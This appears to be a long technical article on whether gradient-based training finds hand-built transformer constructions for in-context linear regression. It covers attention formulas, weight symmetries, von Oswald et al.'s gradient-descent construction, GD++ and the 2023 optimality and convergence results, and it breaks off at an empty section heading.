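# Can gradient-based training find the in-context learning solutions that transformers are known to be able to express?

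## The task, the attention layer and what it means to reach a solution

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens and updates each one with information from the others. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and much of their usefulness comes from in-context learning. A user puts a few worked examples and a new case into the prompt, and the network answers the new case by following the pattern of the examples. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change.

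Theorists study in-context learning mostly on linear regression, which means fitting a linear rule to data, because they know the right answer there and have good algorithms for finding it. In 2022 researchers began to choose transformer weights by hand to solve this problem from examples in the prompt, for instance by carrying out a step of gradient descent on those examples. Such an explicit choice of weights is called a construction. It proves that a transformer can express the algorithm, but not that training will find it. Training starts from small or random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error. It may arrive at the construction, at different weights that compute the same thing, or at something else, and telling these outcomes apart takes some care.

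### In-context linear regression

To make one prompt, draw a vector $w$ of $d$ random numbers. This is the hidden rule. Then draw $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and one further input $x_q$, the query, and label each example with $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The network sees the $N$ pairs and the query, and must output $w \cdot x_q$. Each prompt has a fresh $w$, so the network has to recover the rule, or something equivalent to it, from the pairs. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, arrange the prompt as a matrix with one column per token:

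$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_N & x_q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zero fills the slot where the query's label would go. After the network processes the matrix, the number in that slot is the network's prediction $\hat y$, and the error on this prompt is the squared difference between $\hat y$ and $w \cdot x_q$.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reported the experiment that started this line of work. With $d = 20$, a standard transformer came close to least squares, the classical method that picks the rule with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Least squares reaches zero error once it has 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 at that point and 0.0006 with 40 examples. It did about as well after training on only 10,000 distinct rules. The best of those rules would have given an error of around 0.5 on a new prompt,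 so the transformer cannot have been looking up stored rules.

### The attention layer

An attention layer uses the tokens to compute a key vector and a value vector for each example, and a query vector for the token it is updating. The layer computes the query vector from the query input $x_q$, but the two are different. Each example's score is the dot product of its key with the query vector. The layer multiplies each value by a weight that depends on its example's score, adds up the results, and applies an output matrix to the sum to get the change to the token. One such computation is called a head, and most layers run several heads in parallel and add their results.

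Write $Z$ for the matrix of the $N$ example columns and $z_q$ for the query's column. With softmax attention, the standard kind, a layer of $H$ heads predicts

$$\hat y = \sum_{h=1}^{H} U_h Z \;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(Z^\top W_h z_q\right), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

This is the form in which Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, write it. The key-query matrix $W_h = K_h^\top Q_h$, here with a constant scaling factor absorbed, is the product of the head's key and query weights and fixes how strongly the query attends to each example. The output-value weight $U_h = O_h V_h$ is the product of its output and value weights and fixes what the head writes. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention drops it and uses the scores directly, so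 that an example can also count negatively:

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{h=1}^{H} U_h Z \left(Z^\top W_h z_q\right).$$

Much of the theory concerns a single linear head with merged weights, which means that training adjusts $W$ and $U$ themselves and not the factors behind them. Zhang and colleagues start from full matrices of size $(d+1) \times (d+1)$ and observe that only the last row of the output-value matrix and the first $d$ columns of the key-query matrix affect the prediction. That is exactly half of the entries. If the head also attends only through the inputs and reads only the labels, with strength $u$, the formula shrinks to

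$$\hat y = u \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \left(x_i^\top W x_q\right).$$

The layer's prediction is a weighted sum of the example labels, where each label's weight is how well its input matches the query under $W$. When $W$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, this equals the prediction of a linear model after one gradient step from zero. The 2022 construction relies on this equivalence.

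### What training does to the weights

Real training estimates the error on batches of random prompts. Theorists usually replace this with the population loss, the average over the whole distribution of prompts:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat y - w \cdot x_q)^2\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. (Many papers put a factor ½ in front, which changes only the speed of training.) The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes small steps the opposite way. In the limit of very small steps it becomes gradient flow, a smooth path that obeys

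$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta).$$

Gradient flow stops only at critical points, where the gradient is zero. These include global minima, where the loss is as low as possible, and saddle points, from which the loss can still fall in some direction.

The smallest case that shows all this has $d = 1$. Let $a$ be the output-value weight and $b$ the key-query weight, set the others to zero, and draw the inputs and the rule from the standard normal distribution. The population loss is then $1 - 2ab + (1 + 2/N)(ab)^2$, which for long prompts approaches

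$$L(a, b) = (1 - ab)^2.$$

Its gradient is $\left(-2b(1-ab),\, -2a(1-ab)\right)$. This is zero at the origin and wherever $ab = 1$, so the minima form a curve. The origin, where the loss is 1, is a saddle point because the loss falls from there along the line $a = b$ and rises along the line $a = -b$.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this two-weight system as part of a study of deep linear networks. They noticed that $a^2 - b^2$ never changes during gradient flow, so each path follows a fixed hyperbola until it meets the curve of minima. If $a = b$, the product $ab$ follows an S-shaped curve. If both weights start at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.001, the loss falls slowly from 1 to 0.81 over about 2,900 steps, then drops to 0.01 in the next 1,100. Starting with weights ten times smaller would add about 1,150 steps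 to the slow part. This plateau occurs because the gradient near the saddle is about as small as the weights. According to the analysis in *Focus and Dilution* (2026), attention layers that start from small weights often train in the same way, staying near a saddle point and then leaving abruptly.

Gradient flow does not reach a solution from every starting point. If it starts on the line $a = -b$, it converges to the origin instead. Any perturbation off the line, however small, prevents this, so a random start avoids it with probability one. Still, the example shows why convergence proofs place conditions on the initial weights.

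### Weights that differ and compute the same thing

Suppose a researcher works out the solution $a = 2$, $b = 1/2$ by hand. Training from a small positive start with $a = b$ ends at $a = b = 1$. The weights differ, but both networks compute the same function. Comparing weights therefore makes sense only after allowing for symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged.

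The rescaling in this example works for any linear attention layer, because multiplying the output-value weight by $c$ and the key-query matrix by $1/c$ leaves every prediction unchanged. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) proved in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* that this is the only freedom for almost all merged weights of a single linear head, if one looks at the layer's output for every token. (On the regression task, which reads out a single number, the idle half of the entries is also free.) Softmax attention lacks this freedom because doubling the scores makes the attention weights more uneven, and no change to the output-value weight can undo that. They also showed that the function computed by one softmax layer generically determines the merged weights. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, extended this to stacks of single-head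 softmax layers, where the function generically determines the scores and the combined value map, both expressed in terms of the original input.

Real transformers train keys and queries separately, which gives them a much larger symmetry. Multiplying both by the same orthogonal matrix $O$ leaves the attention scores unchanged, because $(OK)^\top (OQ) = K^\top Q$. Any invertible matrix also works if the queries are multiplied by its inverse transpose. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this symmetry and a similar one in the output and value weights. The heads can also be reordered, since the layer only adds them up, so a layer with eight heads has 40,320 equivalent orderings. Linear heads that read only the labels have even more freedom, because the prediction depends only on the sum of the products $u_h W_h$, which can be divided among the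 heads in infinitely many ways.

Chen and colleagues note that merging keys and queries removes the rotations without changing what the layer can compute. Merging can still change training, because a symmetry preserves the loss but not its gradient. In the toy example, the points $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(7.1, 0.071)$ both have a loss of 0.25, but the slope at the second is seven times as steep. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the general rule for attention heads. When the queries are scaled up and the keys down by the same factor, their gradients scale in opposite directions. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites earlier work on linear attention which found that merged and separate weights can follow very different paths during training, so a convergence proof for merged weights does not automatically cover separate ones.

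### Same loss, same predictions, same weights

People who write that a transformer "learned gradient descent" may mean different things. The weakest claim is that the trained network reaches the same loss as the construction. A stronger claim is that the two make the same predictions on each prompt, and it matters a great deal whether this holds only for prompts like those in training or for others too. The strongest is that the weights themselves match up to symmetry, which guarantees equal predictions on every prompt and hence equal loss. Equal loss does not guarantee equal predictions, nor do equal predictions guarantee matching weights.

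Two formulas for $d = 1$ show how much the claims can differ. One predicts $x_q \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum x_i y_i$, and the other predicts the least-squares answer, $x_q \cdot \sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$. If the inputs have variance 1 and the prompt is long, $\sum x_i^2$ is close to $N$ and the two predictions are nearly equal. If all the example inputs are multiplied by ten and the labels still follow the same rule, least squares is still exactly right, but the first formula gives a hundred times the correct answer. This is a covariate shift, in which the inputs come from a different distribution than in training. Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from a task shift, where the labels follow a different sort of rule, and a query shift, where only the query comes from a different distribution.

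Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, tested all three claims separately. They compared losses, then predictions on 10,000 fresh tasks and how each prediction changes with the query. They acknowledged that "the underlying algorithms could still be different", so they also tested inputs outside the training range and compared the weights. For the weights, they corrected for scale, averaged the trained and hand-built settings, and checked whether the average had the same loss. The correction is essential because solutions that differ only in scale can have an average with a higher loss. In the toy problem, $(2, 1/2)$ and $(1/2, 2)$ both have zero loss, but their average has a loss of 0.32.

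Many later disputes come from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, accept that trained transformers match the performance of least squares but deny that they carry it out. Their networks failed once the distribution of prompts shifted, and the behaviour tracked spectral features of the training data, which *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) interprets as a sign of memorisation. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on problems with 20 examples in 5 dimensions, then made the hidden rules, and therefore the labels, ten times larger. The transformer's mean squared error grew by a factor of $10^8$. A fixed number of gradient descent steps kept roughly the same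 precision, so the transformer had not learned gradient descent in the sense that a numerical analyst would accept.

### Why expressing an algorithm does not imply learning it

A construction is a single point in the space of weights, and training need not lead to it. It need not even be a minimum of the training loss. With $N = 10$ in the one-dimensional example, the natural hand-built choice $ab = 1$ has a loss of 0.2, while the lowest loss is 0.167, at $ab = 0.83$. Training that started exactly at the construction would move away from it. Even if a construction is a global minimum, a gradient method may still fail to reach it from the usual starting weights. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) makes this objection to the whole family of multi-layer constructions, for which there is "no guarantee that one can algorithmically find" the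 weights. Von Oswald and colleagues had the same doubt about a rival construction from 2022, which needed several layers for one gradient step.

Noise in training can be enough to keep a network from learning a solution it can express. Liu and colleagues showed that networks built only from polynomial operations, a class that includes linear attention, can express gradient descent almost exactly, with errors around $10^{-13}$, but standard training stalled at errors near $10^{-5}$. They traced the shortfall to noise from small training batches. With a learning rate that adapts to this noise and an averaging of the updates, three-layer models learned a single gradient step to near machine precision. They also proved that one softmax attention head cannot exactly square a number, however it is trained.

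The training data can also determine whether training finds the solution. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a different task, deciding which points in a network are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve it for graphs of diameter up to $3^L$, where the diameter is the longest of the shortest routes between any two points. Training graphs within that limit push the model towards the correct algorithm, while larger ones push it towards a crude rule that counts how many links each point has. Which one it learns depends on whether most of the training graphs are within the limit. Standard transformers, too, learned the exact algorithm when the researchers removed the larger graphs from the training data.

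## 2022: a hand-built gradient step, and the first trained networks compared with it

The transformer that nearly matched least squares in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* followed the standard design of the language model GPT-2, with 12 layers, 8 heads and 9.5 million weights. It trained for 500,000 steps on random prompts. It still did fairly well when the example inputs came from one region and the query from another, but rescaling the inputs hurt it much more. With 40 examples, tripling the inputs raised the error from 0.0006 to 0.58, whereas tripling the hidden rule's coefficients raised it only to 0.028. Exact least squares makes no error in either case. The experiment measured the network's predictions, not how the network computes them.

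### Algorithms assembled from transformer layers

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, first constructed transformers by hand and then studied trained ones. They showed that a single transformer layer can move numbers between tokens, multiply or divide them, or apply a linear map, and they combined such layers to implement two algorithms. The first takes a gradient step on one example, using a fixed number of layers and hidden vectors (the numbers that the network keeps for each token) whose size grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$. The second performs an update of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, a shortcut for correcting the inverse of a matrix when one more example arrives, and its hidden vectors grow as $d^2$. The paper notes that these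 constructions give a network size sufficient to implement each algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it.

Their best trained network had 16 layers. On noiseless prompts with $d = 8$, the squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, many rules fit the data perfectly, and the network's predictions agreed with the rule that has the smallest weights, which is the one least squares gives. Networks with one layer came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close, those with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

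These results compare only predictions. Akyürek and colleagues learned little about the inside of the networks, but what they found suggests that training had not found their constructions. Hidden vectors of length 16 were enough for ridge-like predictions at $d = 8$, and length 32 at $d = 16$, while one construction needs on the order of $d^2$ numbers. They also trained small auxiliary networks to read intermediate results out of the hidden vectors. These recovered the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares rule from around layer 12. But a linear readout did worse than a nonlinear one, even though the constructions store both quantities in linear form.

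### One gradient step in one layer

Von Oswald and colleagues gave a far smaller construction in a paper first circulated in 2022. It needs only one head of linear attention, because it changes the data without representing a rule explicitly.

Start with ordinary gradient descent on the examples of one prompt. Let $v$ be the current guess at the hidden rule, with squared error

$$\ell(v) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (v \cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

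If the guess starts at zero, one step with learning rate $\eta$ moves it to

$$\Delta v = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i.$$

The residual $y_j - \Delta v \cdot x_j$ is the part of each label that the new guess doesn't explain. An algorithm can either store $\Delta v$ and keep the labels, or replace each label with its residual and discard $\Delta v$. Replacing the labels suits attention, since an attention layer adds its output to each token.

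Take the example tokens $(x_j, y_j)$ and the query token $(x_q, 0)$, split every weight matrix into blocks, with the first $d$ rows and columns for the input and the last for the label, and set

$$K = Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad O = \frac{\eta}{N} I.$$

The key and query matrices $K$ and $Q$ erase the label and keep the input, so the score between example $i$ and token $j$ is $x_i \cdot x_j$. The value matrix $V$ does the reverse. It erases the input and flips the sign of the label, which gives the value $(0, -y_i)$. The output matrix $O$ multiplies by the learning rate and divides by the number of examples. Adding up the values, weighted by the scores, changes token $j$ to

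$$\begin{pmatrix} x_j \\ y_j \end{pmatrix} + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -y_i \end{pmatrix} (x_i \cdot x_j) = \begin{pmatrix} x_j \\ y_j - \Delta v \cdot x_j \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each label slot now holds the residual left after one gradient step. The query token has no label, so its slot starts at 0, and the same update changes it to $-\Delta v \cdot x_q$. Flipping the sign gives the prediction a linear model would make after that step.

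For example, a prompt with $d = 1$ might contain the examples $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 6)$, which follow the hidden rule "multiply by 3", and a query of 4. With $\eta = 0.2$, $\Delta v$ is $0.1 \times (3 + 12) = 1.5$. The labels 3 and 6 become 1.5 and 3, and the query's slot becomes $-6$, which gives a prediction of 6, half of the correct 12. A second identical layer receives the labels 1.5 and 3, computes a further change of 0.75, and moves the slot to $-9$, for a prediction of 9. A third layer would bring the prediction to 10.5. Each added layer therefore takes another gradient step, because the gradient on the original labels at the current guess equals the gradient on the residuals at a guess of zero.

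The full version allows a nonzero starting guess $w_0$, which is stored in the lower left block of $V$, and the query's slot must then start at $-w_0 \cdot x_q$. Von Oswald and colleagues started from zero in all their gradient descent comparisons. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) restates the construction and its assumptions: no softmax, an input and its label in the same token, and a start at zero. Practical transformers violate these assumptions, so the paper treats the result as a theoretical baseline and warns against using it to explain in-context learning in practice.

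### Whether training finds these weights

For the main experiment, von Oswald and colleagues used prompts with 10 examples in 10 dimensions. They drew the input coordinates uniformly between −1 and 1 and the hidden rule from a standard normal distribution. The network was a single linear head with all its weights free, initialized randomly with a standard deviation of 0.002. They trained it with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, on a new batch of 2,048 prompts at every step. They compared it with the hand-built layer, whose only free parameter is the learning rate $\eta$, and chose the best value of $\eta$ by a search over 10,000 prompts.

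The trained layer's loss fell to that of the hand-built layer within about 5,000 training steps. That loss is still high, because the best single gradient step removes only about half of the error a network would make by always answering zero, while least squares solves these prompts exactly. The interesting question is whether the trained layer makes the same mistakes as the gradient step.

On fresh prompts, the trained head's predictions nearly matched those of the construction. With the examples fixed, a linear head's prediction is linear in the query $x_q$, so its derivative with respect to $x_q$ is in effect the rule the head has inferred from the prompt. The researchers also compared the derivatives of the trained head and the construction, and found that they pointed in almost the same direction and were close together.

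To correct the weights for scale before comparing them, they took the average $\beta$ of the diagonal entries of the trained key-query matrix, divided that matrix by $\beta$ and multiplied the output-value weight by $\beta$. They then averaged the result with the hand-built weights, and the averaged network had the same loss as the trained and hand-built networks. Equal loss is fairly weak evidence that the weights match, because the loss is flat near a minimum and small differences in the weights barely change it. Plots of the matrices give more direct evidence. After the rescaling, the trained key-query matrix is visibly the identity on the inputs and zero elsewhere, and the output-value weight has one large entry, in the label's corner.

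The comparison on shifted inputs tested the layer outside its training range. With the learning rate tuned to the original range, one gradient step on inputs twice as large leaves about five times the error of always answering zero. Doubling the inputs quadruples the curvature of the squared error, so the step overshoots. The trained layer's loss rose in the same way as gradient descent's. Matching failures are stronger evidence of similarity here than matching successes. The two also behaved alike on larger hidden rules and on inputs from a mixture of normal, exponential and Laplace distributions.

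Von Oswald and colleagues then applied the trained layer repeatedly to its own output, although it had not been trained this way. Its loss soon diverged, as did the loss from repeated gradient steps with the same learning rate. When they shrank both updates to three quarters of their size, both losses fell together for 50 steps.

How closely the trained layer matches gradient descent depends on how varied the training prompts are. The researchers also trained the layer on a fixed set of prompts, reused at every step. With 128 prompts it failed to align with gradient descent, and with more than 2,048 the alignment was almost perfect. The match also depends on the architecture, since a single softmax head could not match the gradient step, while two heads came much closer.

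### Deeper networks and GD++

A stack of $K$ copies of the construction carries out $K$ gradient steps, but von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained network with $K$ layers usually reaches a lower loss than $K$ steps do. They began with a looped network, which applies one layer twice with the same weights. Early in training its predictions approached those of two gradient steps, but they later moved away as its loss dropped below what two steps can achieve.

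The trained network had learned to change the inputs as well as the labels. The researchers call the resulting algorithm GD++. With $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, each layer carries out

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\, x_j, \qquad y_j \leftarrow y_j - \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_j),$$

where $\gamma$ is one additional number and both updates use the tokens as they enter the layer. The same head can do both jobs. The scores stay as they were, the value matrix now lets the input through, and the output matrix multiplies it by $-\gamma$:

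$$V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad O = \begin{pmatrix} -\gamma I & 0 \\ 0 & \eta/N \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new inputs would be useless in a one-layer network, because no later layer uses them. With two or more layers, they help by improving the conditioning of the problem. The examples in a prompt spread further in some directions than in others, and the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $S$ measure this spread. A gradient step multiplies the remaining error along each eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda/N$. The learning rate must be small enough not to overshoot where $\lambda$ is largest, so the error shrinks slowly where $\lambda$ is smallest. The number of steps gradient descent needs therefore depends on the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

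Changing the inputs replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda\,(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2.$$

Small eigenvalues hardly change, while large ones shrink a lot. On prompts with 25 examples, the eigenvalues lay between 0.097 and 7.7 across 10,000 tasks, a ratio of about 80. The trained two-layer network had $\gamma = 0.099$, which reduces this range to between 0.095 and at most 1.5, a ratio of about 16. The labels are still a linear function of the new inputs, though a different one, and the query is transformed in the same way, so the next layer faces another, easier regression problem. If $\gamma$ is too large, $1 - \gamma\lambda$ comes close to zero for the largest eigenvalues and the layer nearly erases those directions. For 25 examples, the condition numbers rose steeply when $\gamma$ went above 0.1, just above the trained value.

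With $\eta$ and $\gamma$ tuned, GD++ matched the looped network's loss and predictions, including on shifted inputs. As before, averaging the trained weights with the GD++ weights left the loss unchanged, and the same held for a layer looped ten times.

The evidence is weaker for a five-layer network whose layers each have their own weights. GD++ needed a separate $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all, to align its predictions almost perfectly with the network's. Averaging its weights with the network's after the simple rescaling raised the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues explain that the freedom to rescale one layer interacts with the same freedom in the next, so one correction per layer is not enough. Their claim for deep networks is therefore about the networks' behaviour, not their weights. They report that the averaging worked only for some seeds, and they left better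 corrections to future work.

Even the evidence on behaviour is less decisive for five layers than for one. The five-layer loss is close to zero, so any two accurate methods would agree on the training prompts, and the match between the network and GD++ worsened on inputs far from the training range. The researchers also clipped token values to the range −10 to 10 in these deeper networks to keep training stable, which caps the loss at the extremes. A 12-layer network with four heads per layer and the usual nonlinear sublayers (MLPs) still resembled GD++ closely.

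Later work showed that GD++ is a better algorithm than its name suggests. Plain gradient descent takes a number of steps proportional to the condition number $\kappa$, times $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for an accuracy of $\epsilon$. Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that with suitable settings GD++ takes on the order of

$$\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$$

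steps. That is the rate of second-order methods such as Newton's, which use the curvature of the error as well as its slope and, once close, roughly double the number of correct digits at each step. The theorem establishes that good settings exist, which is again a statement about what the network can express.

The result helps to reconcile two accounts of what deep transformers learn. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained standard softmax transformers and read out a prediction after every layer. The predictions improved at the rate of an iterative Newton method, with each middle layer matching about three iterations, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. Fu and colleagues offered this as evidence against the gradient descent account, and later cited the theorem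 as support for their view. GD++ is consistent with both accounts because it is gradient descent on inputs that each layer has reshaped. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear transformers to fill in missing blocks of matrices and worked out the update rule from the trained weights. They found the same rule in three computational settings and proved that it also converges at a second-order rate when the network can use all the data at once.

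Training does not always produce GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues added label noise whose strength varied from prompt to prompt. Linear transformers with fewer restrictions on their weights learned to take smaller steps on noisier prompts, and they reached a lower loss than GD++, which behaved as if every prompt were equally noisy.

### Inputs and labels in separate tokens

The construction assumes that each token contains both an input and its label. Language models don't receive data in this form, and the two studies that opened this line of work placed inputs and labels in alternating tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one attention layer, linear or softmax, can use the tokens' position markers to copy each label into the token containing its input. A second layer can then take the gradient step.

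They then trained a two-layer network on sequences of alternating input and label tokens. Its loss matched that of one gradient step but went no lower, as one would expect if the first layer is used for copying. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's output for an input token became sensitive to the next token, which holds the label, and to no other. Training took about ten times as long as for the one-layer network, up to 40,000 steps compared with about 5,000, and its speed varied widely between random seeds.

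The researchers could not train the network with linear attention in the first layer and had to use softmax there instead. Their own proof shows that a linear layer can do the copying, so the network can express a solution that their training runs did not find.

### Sudden drops and missing proofs

Training time in the one-layer experiment was also unpredictable. For some of the ten random seeds, the loss stayed almost flat for a very long time, then fell abruptly to the level of the gradient step. Using two linear heads instead of one made training fast and reliable, but von Oswald and colleagues left the cause to later study. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* reports the same pattern, with a flat period that varied between runs and seemed to grow with the input dimension. At 50 dimensions, the loss barely moved in 500,000 steps. It came close to the optimum only when the researchers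 trained on 5-dimensional inputs first and raised the dimension gradually. Stopping such a run during the flat period could therefore lead researchers to conclude wrongly that training cannot find the solution.

None of these studies gave a way to predict whether a training run would succeed. The experiments on a single linear layer and on looped layers gave good evidence that training reaches the hand-built weights, but only for small problems and tiny starting weights. Von Oswald and colleagues conjectured that a gradient step is the best that one head can do with its limited capacity, but they did not prove this, or that training from small random weights converges to a gradient step.

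## 2023: proof that one layer of linear attention converges to a gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues' conjecture raises the questions of whether a gradient step is the best that one linear head can do and whether training reaches that solution. The first depends only on where the loss is lowest, while the second also depends on the path from the starting weights. In mid-2023, three groups independently answered the first question for a single layer of linear attention. One of them also answered the second, for a particular way of choosing the starting weights.

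### The best that one layer can do

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, allowed the inputs to spread unevenly. They drew them from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction. The hidden rule still came from a standard normal distribution. For a head that attends through the inputs with key-query matrix $W$ and reads the labels with strength $u$, they proved that the loss is as low as possible when

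$$uW = \Gamma^{-1}, \qquad \Gamma = \left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\right)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\, I,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$, the trace, is the sum of the variances of all the input coordinates. The head then predicts

$$\hat y = x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\right).$$

The bracket is the rule that one gradient step from zero produces with a learning rate of 1. Multiplying it by a fixed matrix makes this a step of preconditioned gradient descent, which adapts the step to how the data is distributed.

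The matrix matters when the input coordinates have different variances. Suppose $d = 2$, $N = 40$, and the variances are 4 and ¼. A plain gradient step recovers, on average, 4 times the first coefficient of the hidden rule and ¼ of the second, so no single learning rate suits both. Multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$, which has diagonal entries 0.25 and 4, would make both right on average. The optimal $\Gamma^{-1}$ has diagonal entries 0.24 and 2.76, so it recovers 95% of the first coefficient but only 69% of the second. It shrinks the second more because the first coordinate dominates the labels, which makes an estimate of the second from 40 examples noisy. Ahn and colleagues describe the trace term as a regulariser, since it shrinks the estimate most when prompts are short and the inputs vary a lot.

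Ahn and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty of a non-convex loss by splitting it into $d$ parts, one for each coordinate of the query. Each part is a convex function of a product of weights, so its minimum is wherever its gradient vanishes. One choice of weights attains all $d$ minima at once. They also proved a version for attention that replaces negative scores with zero. For white inputs, whose covariance is the identity matrix, the best key-query matrix is still a multiple of the identity, but a larger one, since about half of the examples now contribute nothing. Their results for deeper networks are weaker and mostly concern critical points.

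This theorem identifies one set of optimal weights, but Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that every set of optimal weights computes the same function. They used white inputs and added random noise of variance $s^2$ to the labels. The best possible predictor in this setting is ridge regression. They first showed that the loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the rule the head infers and the ridge rule. A linear head can't reduce that distance to zero, because ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the examples and the head only adds and multiplies.

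The main step of their proof replaces the ridge rule with something the head can compute. If $v$ is the rule the head infers from the prompt, then

$$L = C + \mathbb{E}\left\| v - v_{\text{ridge}} \right\|^2 = C' + \mathbb{E}\left\| v - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i \right\|^2,$$

where $C$ and $C'$ do not depend on the weights. To prove the second equality, they showed that the two expressions have the same gradient at every setting of the weights. Two symmetries of the data do most of the work. Flipping the sign of every label leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged, so many of the averages in the gradient cancel. Rotating all the inputs also leaves the distribution unchanged, which forces the remaining averages to be multiples of the identity matrix. The last expression reaches its lowest value, $C'$, only if $v$ is exactly the result of a gradient step.

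For this layer, then, reaching the lowest loss does guarantee the same predictions as a gradient step, which is not true of transformers in general. The learning rate is not free either. The formula of Mahankali and colleagues simplifies to

$$\eta = \frac{N}{N + d + 1 + s^2},$$

so more noise or a shorter prompt calls for a smaller step.

Mahankali and colleagues then changed the data in two ways. When the inputs are uneven and the hidden rules are distributed so that every input direction contributes equally to the labels, the optimal preconditioner is a multiple of $\Lambda^{-1}$, with no trace term. When the inputs are white and the labels are nonlinear, such as the outputs of a neural network of any depth with random weights, the optimal head still takes a gradient step on a linear regression problem, and only the learning rate may change. They attribute this to the architecture, which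 prevents the head from using the extra structure in the labels.

### The convergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues proved that training reaches the minimum for a single linear attention head with merged weights, under gradient flow on the population loss. The results above do not show this. Their prompts match those of Ahn and colleagues, with noiseless labels, standard normal rules, and normal inputs with any covariance $\Lambda$ that has positive variance in every direction.

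The theorem requires a special start. With $W_{OV}$ for the output-value matrix and $W_{KQ}$ for the key-query matrix, both of size $(d+1) \times (d+1)$, it assumes

$$W_{OV}(0) = \sigma \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{KQ}(0) = \sigma \begin{pmatrix} \Theta\Theta^\top & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $\sigma > 0$ sets the scale, and $\Theta$ is any $d \times d$ matrix with $\Lambda\Theta \neq 0$ and $\|\Theta\Theta^\top\|_F = 1$. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. One way to satisfy this is to draw a random matrix $M$ and divide $MM^\top$ by its norm. The scale must also satisfy

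$$\sigma^2\, \|\Gamma\|_{op}\, \sqrt d < 2,$$

where $\|\Gamma\|_{op}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. Under these conditions gradient flow converges to a global minimum of the loss, and the weights approach

$$W_{KQ} \to \left[\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma^{-2})\right]^{-1/4} \begin{pmatrix} \Gamma^{-1} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} \to \left[\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma^{-2})\right]^{1/4} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

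The two scalar factors cancel in the prediction, which is the preconditioned gradient step above. The theorem identifies the weights that training converges to, including how the overall scale divides between the two matrices, as well as showing that the loss is low.

### How the proof works

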